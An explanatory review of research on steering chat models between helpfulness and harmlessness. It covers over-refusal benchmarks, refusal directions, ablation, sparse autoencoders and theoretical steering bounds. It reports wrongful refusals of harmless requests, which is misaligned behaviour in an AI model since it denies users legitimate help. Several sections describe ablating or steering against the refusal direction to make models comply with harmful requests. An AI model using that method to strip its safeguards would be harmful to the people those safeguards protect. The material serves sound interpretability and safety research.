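# Steering the balance between helpfulness and harmlessness in a trained language model, and whether that balance is a single axis

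## The trade-off, the tools for steering it, and what "a single axis" can mean

A chat model is a language model that, after initial training on large amounts of text, its developer has trained further to hold a conversation and carry out instructions. The developer usually wants the model to be helpful, which means doing well what a legitimate request asks, and harmless, which means not giving assistance that would cause harm. These goals do not conflict for most requests, but near the border between acceptable and unacceptable requests the model can err in two ways. It can answer a harmful question, such as how best to destroy your boss's car, or refuse a harmless one, such as how to kill (that is, stop) a Python process. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) includes both questions in a test designed mainly to catch wrongful refusals.

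A developer can correct either error by training the model again. Steering takes less compute and changes behaviour by editing the numbers the model computes as it runs, without changing its weights. How well steering can work depends on whether helpfulness and harmlessness are a single quantity inside the model, so that any gain in one reduces the other, or several quantities that an edit could change separately.

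### Where the two goals come from

Askell, Bai and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic proposed in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) that an assistant should be helpful, honest and harmless, and they expected the best behaviour to be a compromise between the three. In an appendix, they asked whether helpfulness and harmlessness are distinct. If harm is never in a person's interest, and withholding something that is in their interest always harms them, each criterion reduces to the other. They kept the two separate because, in practice, active harm is easy to distinguish from a withheld benefit. The reduction also works only when one person's interests are at stake. When a user wants help building a bomb to use against others, helping the user harms other people, so helpfulness and harmlessness conflict.

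Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) collected separate datasets for helpfulness and harmlessness in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Crowdworkers conversed with language models, mostly of 52 billion parameters. For the helpfulness data, they asked for assistance and picked the better of two replies. For the harmlessness data, they tried to provoke the model and picked the *more harmful* reply. The researchers then trained preference models, which are networks that score replies, and used the scores as rewards in further training. A preference model trained on only one dataset did much worse than chance on the other, but one trained on a mixture learned both. Weighting harmlessness tenfold reduced accuracy on helpfulness by 7.4% in a preference model of 13 million parameters, but by only 1.5% in one of 52 billion. Bai and colleagues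 suggest that larger models are better at separating reasonable requests from harmful ones, which would mean that part of the conflict comes from models failing to tell them apart.

They also ran into over-refusal. Early versions of their assistant recommended therapy or professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure. They attribute this to flat refusals already scoring very well on provocative prompts, and to refusal being easy to learn, since it requires little more than recognising a harmful request. Because the workers had picked the worst replies, the data also didn't show what an excellent reply to a harmful request looks like. Training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts partly solved the problem. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), the same group started with purely helpful assistants and then set out to add harmlessness.

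### Four outcomes and two rates

A test request is either harmful or harmless, and the model either refuses or answers, so there are four possible outcomes. The refusal rate is the share of harmful requests that the model refuses, and the over-refusal rate is the share of harmless requests that it refuses. A model that refuses everything scores 100% on both, so neither rate is very informative without the other.

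XSTest contains 250 safe questions of ten types, including words with two meanings, figures of speech, violence in video games and private facts about fictional characters. Its 200 unsafe questions are slightly edited versions of safe ones, such as asking how to kill a person instead of a Python process. Röttger and colleagues labelled every reply by hand as full compliance, full refusal or partial refusal. The table shows their percentages as counts and includes partial refusals in the refusals. A system prompt is a standing instruction that precedes the conversation.

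| Model (2023) | Harmful refused | Harmful answered | Harmless refused | Harmless answered | Refusal rate | Over-refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B, original system prompt | 200 | 0 | 149 | 101 | 100% | 59.6% |
| Llama 2 70B, no system prompt | 200 | 0 | 74 | 176 | 100% | 29.6% |
| Mistral 7B, no system prompt | 72 | 128 | 4 | 246 | 36% | 1.6% |
| Mistral 7B, safety system prompt | 193 | 7 | 47 | 203 | 96.5% | 18.8% |
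| GPT-4 | 199 | 1 | 21 | 229 | 99.5% | 8.4% |

For Llama 2 with its original system prompt, the over-refusal rate is 149 / 250 = 59.6%. The safety prompt makes Mistral 7B refuse more unsafe questions but also more safe ones, which is the usual trade-off. Removing the prompt from Llama 2 halves over-refusal without reducing refusals of unsafe questions. This does not clearly show that Llama 2 avoids the trade-off, because the unsafe questions are so blatant that its refusal rate is about as high as it can be, and the test could hardly detect a drop. GPT-4 refuses more unsafe questions and fewer safe ones than the prompted Mistral model. Röttger and colleagues attribute the wrongful refusals to lexical overfitting, in which the models react to a word such as "killing" and miss the sense of the sentence.

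XSTest soon became too easy. Llama 3 70B, from 2024, answers nearly all of its safe questions properly. *OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) therefore used a language model to write harmful prompts and turn each into five that merely look harmful, keeping the rewrites that a majority of three other models judged safe. This gave 80,000 prompts, including a hard subset of about 1,000, and the researchers added 600 toxic prompts as a check. Models that rejected more of the toxic prompts also tended to reject more of the safe ones. Across 32 models, the rank correlation between the two rates was 0.89, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Similarly, GPT-3.5-turbo's over-refusal rate on the hard subset fell from 57.4% to 12.7% between its 2023 and 2024 releases, but the later release rejected only 62% of the toxic prompts.

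The correlation is strong evidence about how developers had trained their models up to 2024, but weak evidence about how any one model works internally. Over-refusal rates on the hard subset are also far higher than in everyday use, because it consists of prompts that at least three of the largest or newest models had refused. Even then, the GPT-4 models were an exception to the correlation, since they rejected many more toxic prompts than the last GPT-3.5-turbo with a similarly low over-refusal rate.

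### Refusal as a stand-in for harmlessness

Both rates count refusals, and most studies measure harmlessness by how often a model refuses harmful requests. The rates depend on whether partial refusals count. If only full refusals count, the refusal rate of the unprompted Mistral model drops from 36% to 23.5%, and the over-refusal rate of Llama 2 with its original prompt drops from 59.6% to 38%. Automatic grading also introduces errors. For example, a search for stock phrases classed GPT-4's advice on disposing of a dead hamster as a refusal because it opened with condolences.

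In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) score each reply on whether it contains a typical refusal phrase and on whether a separate classifier finds its content unsafe. They use both scores because a garbled reply can count as "not refused" and still be harmless.

The refusal rate doesn't capture safe partial answers. Suppose the user who wants to destroy his boss's car gets a reply that doesn't help him do it, but explains the criminal charges he would risk and the ways to pursue a grievance at work. Röttger and colleagues would class this as a full refusal, since it offers only alternatives, while a search for stock refusal phrases would class it as compliance. Bai and colleagues had hoped for this sort of reply from a model they nicknamed the "hostage negotiator", and Cui and colleagues call refusal "a false binary". XSTest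 also simplifies helpfulness by counting any direct attempt at an answer as full compliance, however inaccurate it is.

### The tools: directions, additions, ablations and features

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it represents each token as a list of numbers called an activation. In a real model the list has thousands of entries, but two are enough to show the arithmetic.

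Suppose two harmful requests have the activations (3, 5) and (5, 5), and two harmless requests have (0, 2) and (2, 0). The means are (4, 5) and (1, 1). Their difference, (3, 4), is the *difference-in-means* vector, which points from the average harmless request to the average harmful one. Its length is √(3² + 4²) = 5, so dividing it by 5 gives a direction of length one, r = (0.6, 0.8). Arditi and colleagues computed such a vector from 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, at every layer and each formatting token between the request and the reply, and kept the one that worked best for turning refusal on and off. The method picks up whatever differs on average between the two sets, so if the harmful requests also differ in topic or tone, the vector will contain some of that too.

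*Adding* the vector means replacing an activation x with x + αr, where α is the steering strength. With α = 5, the harmless activation (2, 0) becomes (5, 4). The amount of the activation that lies along r, given by the dot product x·r, rises from 2 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 = 1.2 to 6.2. α has no common scale across models. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) used α = 100 on Gemma 2 9B, 15 on Qwen 7B and 2.5 on Llama 3 8B, and reached near-total refusal in most cases on all three.

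*Ablation* removes the part of an activation x that lies along r, leaving x − (x·r)r. For the harmful activation (5, 5), the dot product is 7, so ablation gives (5 − 4.2, 5 − 5.6) = (0.8, −0.6). The harmless activation (2, 0) becomes (1.28, −0.96). Both now have a component of zero along r, though they still differ at right angles to it. Addition moves every activation by the same step, while ablation moves each by the amount needed to bring its component along r to zero. Arditi and colleagues add their vector at one layer but ablate at all layers, so that no later layer can add the direction back.

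A *sparse autoencoder* is a separate network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. Its encoder gives each feature a strength, which is zero for most features, and its decoder multiplies each strength by that feature's direction and adds the results. O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained one with 24,576 features for Phi-3 Mini, a small open model, and allowed 32 features to be active on any token. Nobody labels the features in advance, so researchers have to work out afterwards what each responds to and what happens when they change it.

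Suppose a dictionary has three features with the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The activation (5, 4) is 2 × (1, 0) + 5 × (0.6, 0.8), so the feature strengths are 2, 0 and 5. Raising the third strength to a fixed 10, which researchers call clamping, gives (8, 8), and lowering it to 0 gives (2, 0). Ablating the direction r = (0.6, 0.8) from the original activation gives (1.28, −0.96) instead, because ablation also removes the part of the first feature's contribution that lies along r. Switching off a refusal feature and ablating a refusal direction are therefore different edits, even when the feature and the direction point the same way.

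### Three claims in one phrase

The statement that helpfulness and harmlessness lie on a single axis can mean any of three things.

The claim that helpfulness and harmlessness lie on a single axis can mean three things. It can mean that the refusal and over-refusal rates for every setting of the model fall on one trade-off curve, which a single setting off the curve would refute. It can mean that one direction in the activations carries both properties, and evidence for this has to come from reading activations. Or it can mean that edits along one direction are enough to raise and lower refusal, which Arditi and colleagues report for 13 open chat models of up to 72 billion parameters.

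A toy model shows how control can be one-dimensional even when representation is not. Its activation has two coordinates, one for how harmful a request is and one for how alarming its wording is. The model refuses when their sum is above 4.

| Request | Harm | Alarm | Sum | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Destroy the boss's car | 4 | 3 | 7 | refused |
| Kill a Python process | 0 | 5 | 5 | refused, wrongly |
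| Empty a relative's savings account, politely phrased | 3 | 1 | 4 | answered, wrongly |
| List the benefits of yoga | 0 | 0 | 0 | answered |

Both rates are 50%. Adding 1 along the harm coordinate raises every sum by 1, so the model also refuses the savings request and the refusal rate reaches 100%. Adding 1 along the alarm coordinate has the same effect on all four requests. If we subtract 2 along either coordinate instead, the model answers the Python question and refuses only the car request. The claim about control is therefore true of this model, because either direction is enough to control refusal, and both give the same trade-off curve. The claim about representation is false, because the two directions are at right angles and stand for different things.

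The claim about the curve also fails, but only under a different kind of edit. The Python question has a higher sum than the savings request, so no uniform addition can make the model refuse the savings request and answer the Python question. Ablating the alarm coordinate and then adding 2 along harm gives sums of 6, 2, 5 and 2, and the model refuses both harmful requests and answers both harmless ones. An experimenter who only added vectors would see one curve and might conclude that the model had only one quantity to steer.

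## What theory predicts about the cost of steering

Adding a vector to a model's activations can make it refuse more harmful requests, but it can also make the model worse at unrelated work that uses the same activations, such as answering an exam question on international law. *Tradeoffs Between Alignment and Helpfulness in Language Models with Steering Methods* (Wolf, Wies and colleagues, 2024) derives a bound on each effect. As the steering strength rises from zero, harmless behaviour should improve in proportion to the strength, while accuracy on unrelated questions should fall in proportion to its square. If that is right, weak steering makes the model more harmless with little loss of accuracy, but the loss outgrows the gain as steering gets stronger.

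### Two bounds

Wolf and colleagues score each possible reply +1 if it is aligned with the desired behaviour and −1 if it is not. Their measure of alignment, B, is the expected score, from −1 to +1. For harmful requests, a refusal counts as +1 and compliance as −1, so a model that refuses 25% of the time scores 0.25 − 0.75 = −0.5. They define helpfulness as the probability that the model answers a question correctly. This measures capability rather than compliance with harmless requests, so a model could score perfectly and still refuse to explain how to kill a Python process.

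The first bound is a floor on alignment:

B(r) ≥ tanh(Δλr + arctanh B₀)

Here r is the steering strength (earlier it was a direction), and B₀ is the score without steering. Tanh is an S-shaped curve that climbs from −1 to +1 and is nearly straight in the middle. Because arctanh is its inverse, the bound equals B₀ when r = 0. λ converts the steering strength into the size of the resulting change at the model's last layer, and Δ is the margin by which that change separates aligned replies from misaligned ones.

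The second bound is a ceiling on the probability P of a correct answer:

P(r) ≤ P₀ / [P₀ + (1 − P₀) · α(1 − ε) · (1 + (λσβ)²r²/2)]

P₀ is the probability without steering, σ is the spread of the random noise that steering adds to the candidate answers, and β depends on how that noise is distributed across the wrong answers to a particular question. ε is the total probability of the unlikely tokens, which the proof ignores. α is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how tight the bound is, with 1 the tightest, and is not the steering strength in this formula.

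The table shows a worked example with invented parameters: B₀ = −0.5, Δλ = 0.5, P₀ = 0.8, a coefficient of 0.05 on r², α = 1 and ε = 0.

| Strength r | Alignment score, at least | Same score as a refusal rate | Accuracy, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.50 | 25% | 0.80 |
| 1 | −0.05 | 48% | 0.79 |
| 2 | 0.42 | 71% | 0.77 |
| 4 | 0.90 | 95% | 0.69 |
| 8 | 1.00 | over 99% | 0.49 |

The first unit of steering strength raises the alignment score by 0.45 and lowers accuracy by about 0.01. Increasing the strength from 4 to 8 raises the score by only 0.10 and lowers accuracy by 0.20.

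The theorem states the slope as Δλ, but the proof in the appendix gives Δλ/2. With the smaller slope, a score of 0.90 requires a strength of 8 instead of 4, and accuracy at that strength is at most 0.49. The curves keep their shapes, but the tradeoff between score and accuracy is considerably worse.

The second bound is a ceiling on accuracy, so it shows how far accuracy must fall at a minimum, but doesn't establish that weak steering causes only a small loss. The ceiling can also be loose. Wolf and colleagues obtain α of 0.5 or less in their results, and with α = 0.5 in the example above, the ceiling stays above the original accuracy of 0.8 until the strength reaches about 4.5. Up to that point, the bound is consistent with no loss of accuracy at all. The case that weak steering causes little loss therefore rests more on the reasoning behind the bound and on experiments than on the inequality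 itself.

### Why one effect is linear and the other quadratic

In its last step, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, and makes each token's probability proportional to e raised to that score. Steering changes the last layer's activation, which shifts each logit. Wolf and colleagues assume the size of this change grows in proportion to the steering strength, and they confirmed this for small strengths on Llama 2 13B and its chat version.

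For the alignment bound, Wolf and colleagues assume linear separability, meaning that the change raises the logit of every aligned reply relative to every misaligned one by at least Δ per unit of its size. The log-odds of an aligned reply then rise by at least Δλr, so the effect is linear from the start. The assumption is plausible because researchers build steering vectors by contrasting good examples with bad ones. However, those examples are usually prompts or statements, and a vector that separates them need not separate the tokens of the model's replies. Wolf and colleagues also prove a weaker version that allows some replies to violate the separation, provided they have little probability and the steering is not too strong.

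For questions unrelated to the steered behaviour, the theory assumes that the change from steering is random noise, as likely to favour a wrong answer as the right one. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 0.8 and two wrong answers 0.1 each. Steering raises one wrong answer's logit by 0.5 relative to the right answer's and lowers the other's by 0.5. Their weights become 0.1 × 1.65 = 0.165 and 0.1 × 0.61 = 0.061, for a total of 0.226 instead of 0.2, and the probability of the right answer falls to 0.8 / 1.026 = 0.78. The boost to one wrong answer slightly outweighs the cut to the other because the exponential function curves upwards. For a small shift x, the linear terms in eˣ + e⁻ˣ cancel, leaving about 2 + x².

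The cancellation fails when steering happens to favour all the wrong answers, or none of them. The theorem excludes these cases, so it holds with probability 1 − 2/T when the model chooses among T answers. For a four-option question that probability is one half, and Wolf and colleagues cover the excluded cases by averaging over many questions. They also show that average accuracy falls to chance as steering strength grows without limit.

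Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, derive similar curves without assuming random noise. They analyse a simplified setting in which each concept is a separate set of tokens and the trained model reproduces the probabilities in the data exactly. As steering strength increases, the probability of the target concept rises along an S-shaped curve. The model's prediction error has no linear term in the steering strength, because a perfectly trained model is already at the minimum of its error, where the slope is zero. The probabilities of most individual tokens rise to a peak and then fall as the strength grows. The position of the peak depends on the prompt, so no single strength is best for every prompt.

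Wolf and colleagues conclude from the first bound that enough steering guarantees an aligned reply to any prompt, including an adversarial one. But this holds only if the vector still separates good replies from bad ones on that prompt, and an attacker would look for prompts where it does not. Strong enough steering would also leave the model guessing the answers to exam questions.

### How well the bounds fit

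Wolf and colleagues tested the theory on Llama 2 13B, which had no safety training, by steering it towards refusing harmful requests and disagreeing with racist statements. They steered the chat version in the opposite direction and repeated the tests on Llama 3.1 8B. Each alignment test used 100 harmful instructions or 100 racist statements. To measure capability, they applied the same steering vectors while the models answered questions on international law, medical genetics and high-school computer science from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark.

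A strength of 2.5 was enough to change the sign of the alignment score for every behaviour, and they judged the loss of accuracy at that strength to be "not too great". Accuracy peaked near zero strength and fell on both sides, roughly following the predicted parabola. The Llama 2 chat model's scores on HumanEval, a programming test, formed a curve of the same shape.

The amounts fit less well. Wolf and colleagues estimated the parameters twice, once by fitting the curves to the results and once by measuring the margin and the noise inside the models.

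| Parameter | From fitted curves | From direct measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Δλ, the rate of gain in alignment | 0.5 to 3 | 0.1 to 0.4 |
| λσβ, which sets the loss of accuracy | 0.33 to 0.66 | 0.1 to 0.4 |

Neither mismatch contradicts the theorems, which set a lower bound on alignment and an upper bound on accuracy. Alignment rose faster than the theorems require given the measured margin, and accuracy mostly fell faster than they require given the measured noise. The loss in accuracy depends on the square of λσβ, so its coefficient is 0.05 to 0.22 in the fits but only 0.005 to 0.08 when calculated from the measurements. The theory therefore predicts the shape of the trade-off much better than its size, and a developer could not use the internal measurements to calculate how much accuracy would be lost for a given amount of refusal.

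The smooth alignment curve also supports the first theorem less than it appears to. In the tests with harmful instructions, the model always produced its most likely next token, so the outcome for each request switched abruptly at some steering strength. The average over 100 requests is smooth because they switched at different strengths, but the theorem predicts a smooth change in probability for each request.

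### Some directions cost more than others

In Wolf and colleagues' bound, one constant sets how much damage a given vector does, and the theory gives no guidance on finding a less damaging one. Several 2026 papers start from the observation that equal steps in different directions can do very different amounts of damage.

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, define the damage as the average squared change along all the meaningful directions that the edit was not supposed to affect. If the edit moves an activation from h to x, this equals (x − h)ᵀΣ(x − h), where the matrix Σ determines how heavily a change in each direction counts. Nobody can list every meaningful direction, so they estimate Σ from the activations that ordinary text produces. Changes count as more damaging along directions where activations are usually large.

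For example, suppose the steering direction is (0.6, 0.8) and the damage from an edit is four times the squared change in the first coordinate plus the squared change in the second. Adding the direction at strength 5 moves the activation by (3, 4) and does 4 × 9 + 16 = 52 units of damage. Moving the activation by (1, 5.5) gives the same change along the direction, since 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 5.5 = 5. This second edit is longer but does 4 × 1 + 30.25 = 34.25 units of damage, about a third less. The method of Nguyen and colleagues solves a similar problem, with the extra condition that the activation must keep its original length.

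They tested the new method on four chat models of 3 to 14 billion parameters, steering against refusal and measuring the success rate as the share of harmful requests the models complied with. On Gemma 2 9B, plain addition reached a success rate of 30–40%, but performance on general tasks dropped by 10–20%. At the same success rate, the new method had up to 20% higher accuracy than plain addition.

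Most of that advantage seems to come from keeping the activation's length fixed rather than from the weighting. Nguyen and colleagues also tried a simple rotation towards the target direction, which keeps the length fixed but weights all directions equally. Averaged over steering strengths, their method's accuracy was within 0.4 percentage points of the rotation's on every model, and sometimes lower. Their method's success rate was at most 2.1 points higher than the rotation's, and on Qwen2.5 14B it was 0.7 points lower.

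On Qwen2.5 14B, the damage measure's correlation with accuracy was stronger than −0.9 on each of six benchmarks. But the data points came from steering at different strengths, and any measure that grows with strength would correlate with falling accuracy. The correlation is therefore weak evidence for this particular weighting.

Another option is to weight directions by how much they change the model's output. *FishBack* (2026) shows that an edit's excess cost over the best edit is half the squared weighted distance between them. An error in a direction that hardly affects the output therefore adds very little cost.

 

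*The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (2026) compares the two approaches on 216 prompts and 16 models. For the same change in the target, ordinary steering disturbed the next-token probabilities 11.5 to 127.1 times as much as steering that took these weights into account. These ratios don't measure lost accuracy.

### Curvature and the small part of a vector that does harm

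Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026), in *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*, looked for the part of the steering vector that causes unwanted effects. They studied four behaviours in Qwen2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B: positive sentiment, correcting misconceptions, respectful replies and refusal. For each behaviour, they chose a token that typically opens the desired reply and defined a loss that is high when that token is unlikely. They then estimated how sharply the loss curves as the steering vector changes in each direction. A small change in the vector has a large and erratic effect along a *sharp* direction and little effect along a *flat* one.

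In all 36 combinations of model, behaviour and layer, the sharpest direction had at least 50 times the curvature of the flattest one found, and up to 3,727 times. The exact ratios mean little because they grow as the estimation runs for longer, but curvature clearly differs greatly between directions. The 15 sharpest directions held only 1–5% of the squared length of a difference-in-means vector. Removing 5% of the squared length shortens the vector by 2.5% and barely changes its direction, with a cosine of 0.975 to the original.

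This small correction had large effects on generated text. At a strength of 5, the original vectors, which should have strengthened refusal, cut Qwen's refusal rate from 78% to 36–44%. The cleaned vectors raised it to 88–98%. On Llama, the original vectors cut the rate from 62% to 24–52%, while the cleaned ones raised it to 74–76%. Each figure comes from 50 replies, and the scoring relied heavily on refusal phrases. On Mistral, this scoring put the unsteered refusal rate at 12%, while scoring by a language model put it at 52%. Under the language model's scoring, the refusal rate was still higher with the cleaned vector (88%) than with the original (68%).

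The evidence that removing the sharp part helps is stronger than the evidence that sharp directions reverse the intended behaviour. Azizi and colleagues conclude that they do reverse it, because steering with the sharp part alone pushed the wrong way on 53–100% of inputs. But random directions also pushed the wrong way on 60–86% of inputs in most conditions, so only the higher figures, such as 100% for refusal on Llama, are clearly worse than those for random directions.

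The curvature results also fit poorly with the weighting that Nguyen and colleagues use. In a check on one layer of Qwen, the directions of highest curvature overlapped with the directions along which activations vary most only about as much as two random sets would. The two papers therefore differ on which directions are problematic for steering, though they measure different problems. Nguyen and colleagues are concerned with damage to unrelated features, and Azizi and colleagues with unstable control of the intended behaviour.

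### Over-refusal is not random noise

None of these results establishes how steering affects over-refusal. Wolf and colleagues' quadratic loss in performance applies to questions unrelated to the steered behaviour, but a harmless request with alarming wording is related to refusal. If a vector also favours refusing such a request over answering it, the reasoning behind the first bound applies, and wrongful refusals rise linearly. With the invented slope of 0.5, a model that refuses a harmless request 10% of the time would refuse it at least 23%, 45% and 86% of the time at strengths 1, 2 and 4. Weak steering could then greatly increase over-refusal while barely reducing exam accuracy.

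The choice of vector can greatly affect over-refusal, as Azizi and colleagues found in a check on 100 safe XSTest prompts. At a strength of 1, the original vector raised Qwen's over-refusal rate from 4% to 16%, and the cleaned one raised it to 11%. At a strength of 2, the original vector produced full refusals on 53% of the safe prompts and the cleaned one on 6%. On Llama, the over-refusal rate stayed at 11–12% with either vector. The main tests on harmful requests used a strength of 5, so these figures do not show whether the cleaned vector gives a better trade-off curve or just steers less strongly at a given setting.

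In the theory, the effect of steering depends on the margin Δ, which can differ from one request to another. A vector with the same margin on harmful requests and on harmless ones that look alarming raises both refusal rates together. A vector with a wide margin on harmful requests and none on harmless ones would raise refusals only on the harmful requests. Wolf and colleagues take the steering direction as given, so their bounds hold whether helpfulness and harmlessness share one direction or have several.

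## Reading activations: where harmful, harmless and wrongly refused requests lie

Steering may not be able to change refusal and over-refusal separately if, in a model's activations, the harmless requests it wrongly refuses differ from other harmless requests in the same direction as harmful requests do. Researchers can look into this before steering by recording the activations on each kind of request and comparing where they lie.

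### One direction for correct refusals, several for wrongful ones

Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, made this comparison on Llama 3.1 8B. They gave the model texts that ranged from innocuous to harmful, with one of five tasks: classifying sentiment, translating, rephrasing, decrypting a cipher or answering a question from a supplied passage. They counted a refusal as over-refusal when the task was harmless, even if the text was not. For example, classifying the sentiment of "How to kill a person?" takes one word, which would not help anyone kill. The results may not carry over to direct questions such as how to kill a Python process, where nothing in the request is harmful.

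Two difference-in-means vectors, computed from activations at the final token, start at the mean of the harmless requests that the model answered. One leads to the mean of the harmful requests that it refused, and the other to the mean of the over-refused requests. The harmful-refusal vector worked across tasks. At layer 11, the refused harmful requests and the answered harmless ones hardly overlapped along it, and ablating it cut the refusal rate from 68% to 20%. This agrees with what Arditi and colleagues found for refusal in general.

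Over-refusals were less uniform. In the middle layers, the activations formed clusters by task, and over-refused translation requests lay among the answered ones, slightly displaced from them. Maskey and colleagues measured how well the clusters separated with a silhouette score, which compares each point's distance to its own group with its distance to the nearest other group. The score runs from −1 to 1, and higher values mean cleaner separation. It peaked at 0.45 at layer 12 for the five tasks, and at 0.17 in a later layer for refused and answered requests within a task. The clusters partly reflect the wording of the prompts. All translation prompts begin with the same instruction, so their activations would probably lie close together whether the model answered or refused.

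At layer 17, the cosine between the two vectors was 0.41. Squaring this shows that only 17% of the over-refusal vector's squared length lies along the harmful-refusal direction, so ablating that direction leaves the other 83% in place. Both vectors start from the same mean, which can by itself produce a cosine this large. If the three means were equally far apart, the cosine would be 0.5, even if the two kinds of refusal had nothing special in common. The measured cosine is therefore not clear evidence of a shared component, even though two random directions in Llama's 4,096-dimensional space would typically have a cosine of only about 0.02 in size.

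The five-task data also contain only 48 over-refusals, 20 from sentiment analysis and 28 from translation, while more than half of the answered requests came from other tasks. If the over-refusal vector pools all tasks, as the paper's formula does, it partly reflects differences between tasks, which could raise or lower the cosine.

Maskey and colleagues therefore extended the study to twelve tasks, 3,725 prompts and two more models. For each model, they computed a refusal direction for each task and measured how much of this set of directions a single direction could capture. The share would be 100% if every task had the same direction.

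| Model | Captured, harmful refusals | Captured, over-refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.7% | 46.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 78.9% | 74.6% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 73.5% | 67.3% |

A single direction describes harmful refusals about equally well in all three models, but over-refusals clearly need more than one direction only in Llama. The cosine between the directions for the two kinds of refusal was 0.67 in Llama and 0.90 in Gemma, where they nearly coincide. Maskey and colleagues therefore describe their result on over-refusal as established for Llama and weaker in the other models.

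Even the Llama result may be partly noise. Of the model's 233 over-refusals, 155 came from one task, picking out keywords, and most other tasks had fewer than 20. When the true displacement is small and the mean is taken over a dozen prompts, random variation between prompts can make the directions for different tasks look more different than they are.

### Global and task-conditioned steering

If over-refusals depend on the task, steering that takes the task into account should correct them with fewer side effects. Maskey and colleagues tested this on Llama by comparing global ablation of the harmful-refusal direction with their earlier task-conditioned method, which steers within each harmless task's region of activation space.

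| | Before steering | Global ablation | Task-conditioned steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over-refusal rate | 55% | 25% | 0% |
| Refusal rate on harmful requests | 65% | 20% | 30% |
| Fall in over-refusal ÷ fall in refusal | – | 0.67 | 1.57 |

Global ablation removed 30 percentage points of over-refusal and 45 points of correct refusal. Task-conditioned steering removed 55 points of over-refusal and 35 points of correct refusal. It did better on both rates, so the two methods aren't just different points on one trade-off curve. However, it still removed more than half of the correct refusals, and the model then refused only 30% of harmful requests, which is too few to be safe.

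The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of using the task. Steering at layer 30 alone reduced over-refusal from 55% to about 18%, which also beats global ablation, so some of the advantage may come from choosing better layers. Maskey and colleagues ran each evaluation once and did not trace a full curve of results across steering strengths for either method. Other researchers have built detectors to select which inputs to steer, and their results give a better idea of what selective steering can achieve.

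### What a probe detects

A linear probe is a classifier that multiplies each entry of an activation by a learned weight, adds the results and compares the sum with a threshold. Maskey and colleagues trained one at each layer to distinguish over-refusals from correct refusals. The probes were almost perfectly accurate from the first layer onwards.

The probe's success at the first layer is a reason to doubt that it detects a difference in how the model represents the two kinds of refusal. By that layer, the model has done little more than look up the words of the request, so it is unlikely to have worked out whether a refusal is appropriate. The over-refused prompts opened with stock instructions such as "Translate the following sentence", while many of the harmful ones were direct requests from another dataset. A classifier that only recognised the stock instructions would do very well.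 Maskey and colleagues concede that the probe may have relied on such surface differences. Difference-in-means vectors can also pick them up.

Their probe for distinguishing wrongly refused requests from answered ones is more informative. Its accuracy rose gradually and peaked in the middle layers, which suggests that it used something the model had computed rather than just individual words. A stricter test would use pairs of requests with nearly the same wording, as XSTest does, and apply the probe to a dataset from a different source.

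Refusal rates give some evidence of task dependence without a probe. In the larger study, Llama wrongly refused 36.7% of harmless translation prompts and 24% of keyword prompts, but only 1.6% of prompts asking it to label parts of speech. The tasks used different numbers of texts, so the rates are not perfectly comparable, but Maskey and colleagues report that the same text could lead to a refusal under one task and an answer under another.

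Even a well-controlled probe would show only that the activations contain the information. Researchers have to change the activations to find out whether the model uses it. Maskey and colleagues replaced the output of one attention head (a component that moves information between tokens) on a refused prompt with its output on an answered prompt. The most effective heads reversed only 3 of 49 over-refusals, and no head they tried reversed any of 10 correct refusals. They infer that many components contribute to each refusal. The test gives little evidence that either kind of refusal is located in a particular part of the model.

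### The case against a separate safety subspace

*Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct* (Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues, 2025) seems to contradict these findings. The paper reports a search for a subspace that holds only safety in five Llama and Qwen models of about 1 to 7 billion parameters, which found none in either the weights or the activations. A subspace is everything that can be reached by combining a given set of directions, as two directions span a plane.

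For their tests on weights, they extracted the directions in which safety training had changed a model's weights most, then trained the model further on either maths problems or harmful replies. In the first test, they kept only the part of the new change that lay in those directions. Keeping them mattered for both kinds of training, whereas directions specific to safety should have mattered only for the harmful training. With a quarter of the directions kept, the maths accuracy of the smallest Qwen model rose from 47% to 53%, compared with 50% for random directions. Its harmfulness score, on a scale from 1 to 5, rose from 1.55 to 1.80, compared with about 1.65 for random directions.

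The second test used training data that were 20% harmful. Removing the safety-training directions from the resulting change made the model less harmful but also worse at maths, so the harmful part could not be filtered out separately. The third test compared the changes directly. The change from harmful training overlapped more with the change from maths training than with the change from safety training, although harmful and safety training push behaviour in opposite directions. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that the main directions of change are those in which training has a large effect on the model, whatever it is learning.

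The activation test ran 5,000 maths problems and two sets of 5,000 harmful prompts through the models. For each set, the directions that accounted for most of the activations' squared length defined a subspace, and the test measured how much these subspaces overlapped. A score of 0 means two subspaces are at right angles, and 1 means the smaller lies entirely inside the larger. The two harmful sets sometimes overlapped more with the maths problems than with each other.

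This test can miss a direction that separates harmful from harmless requests perfectly. Suppose the harmful requests have the activations (10, 1) and (−10, 1), and the harmless ones have (10, −1) and (−10, −1). In each set, the first coordinate accounts for 200 of the 202 units of squared length, so both sets have the same main direction and the overlap is 1. It is still 1 if we include the second coordinate. But the sign of the second coordinate separates the two sets perfectly, and their difference in means, (0, 2), lies along the second axis.

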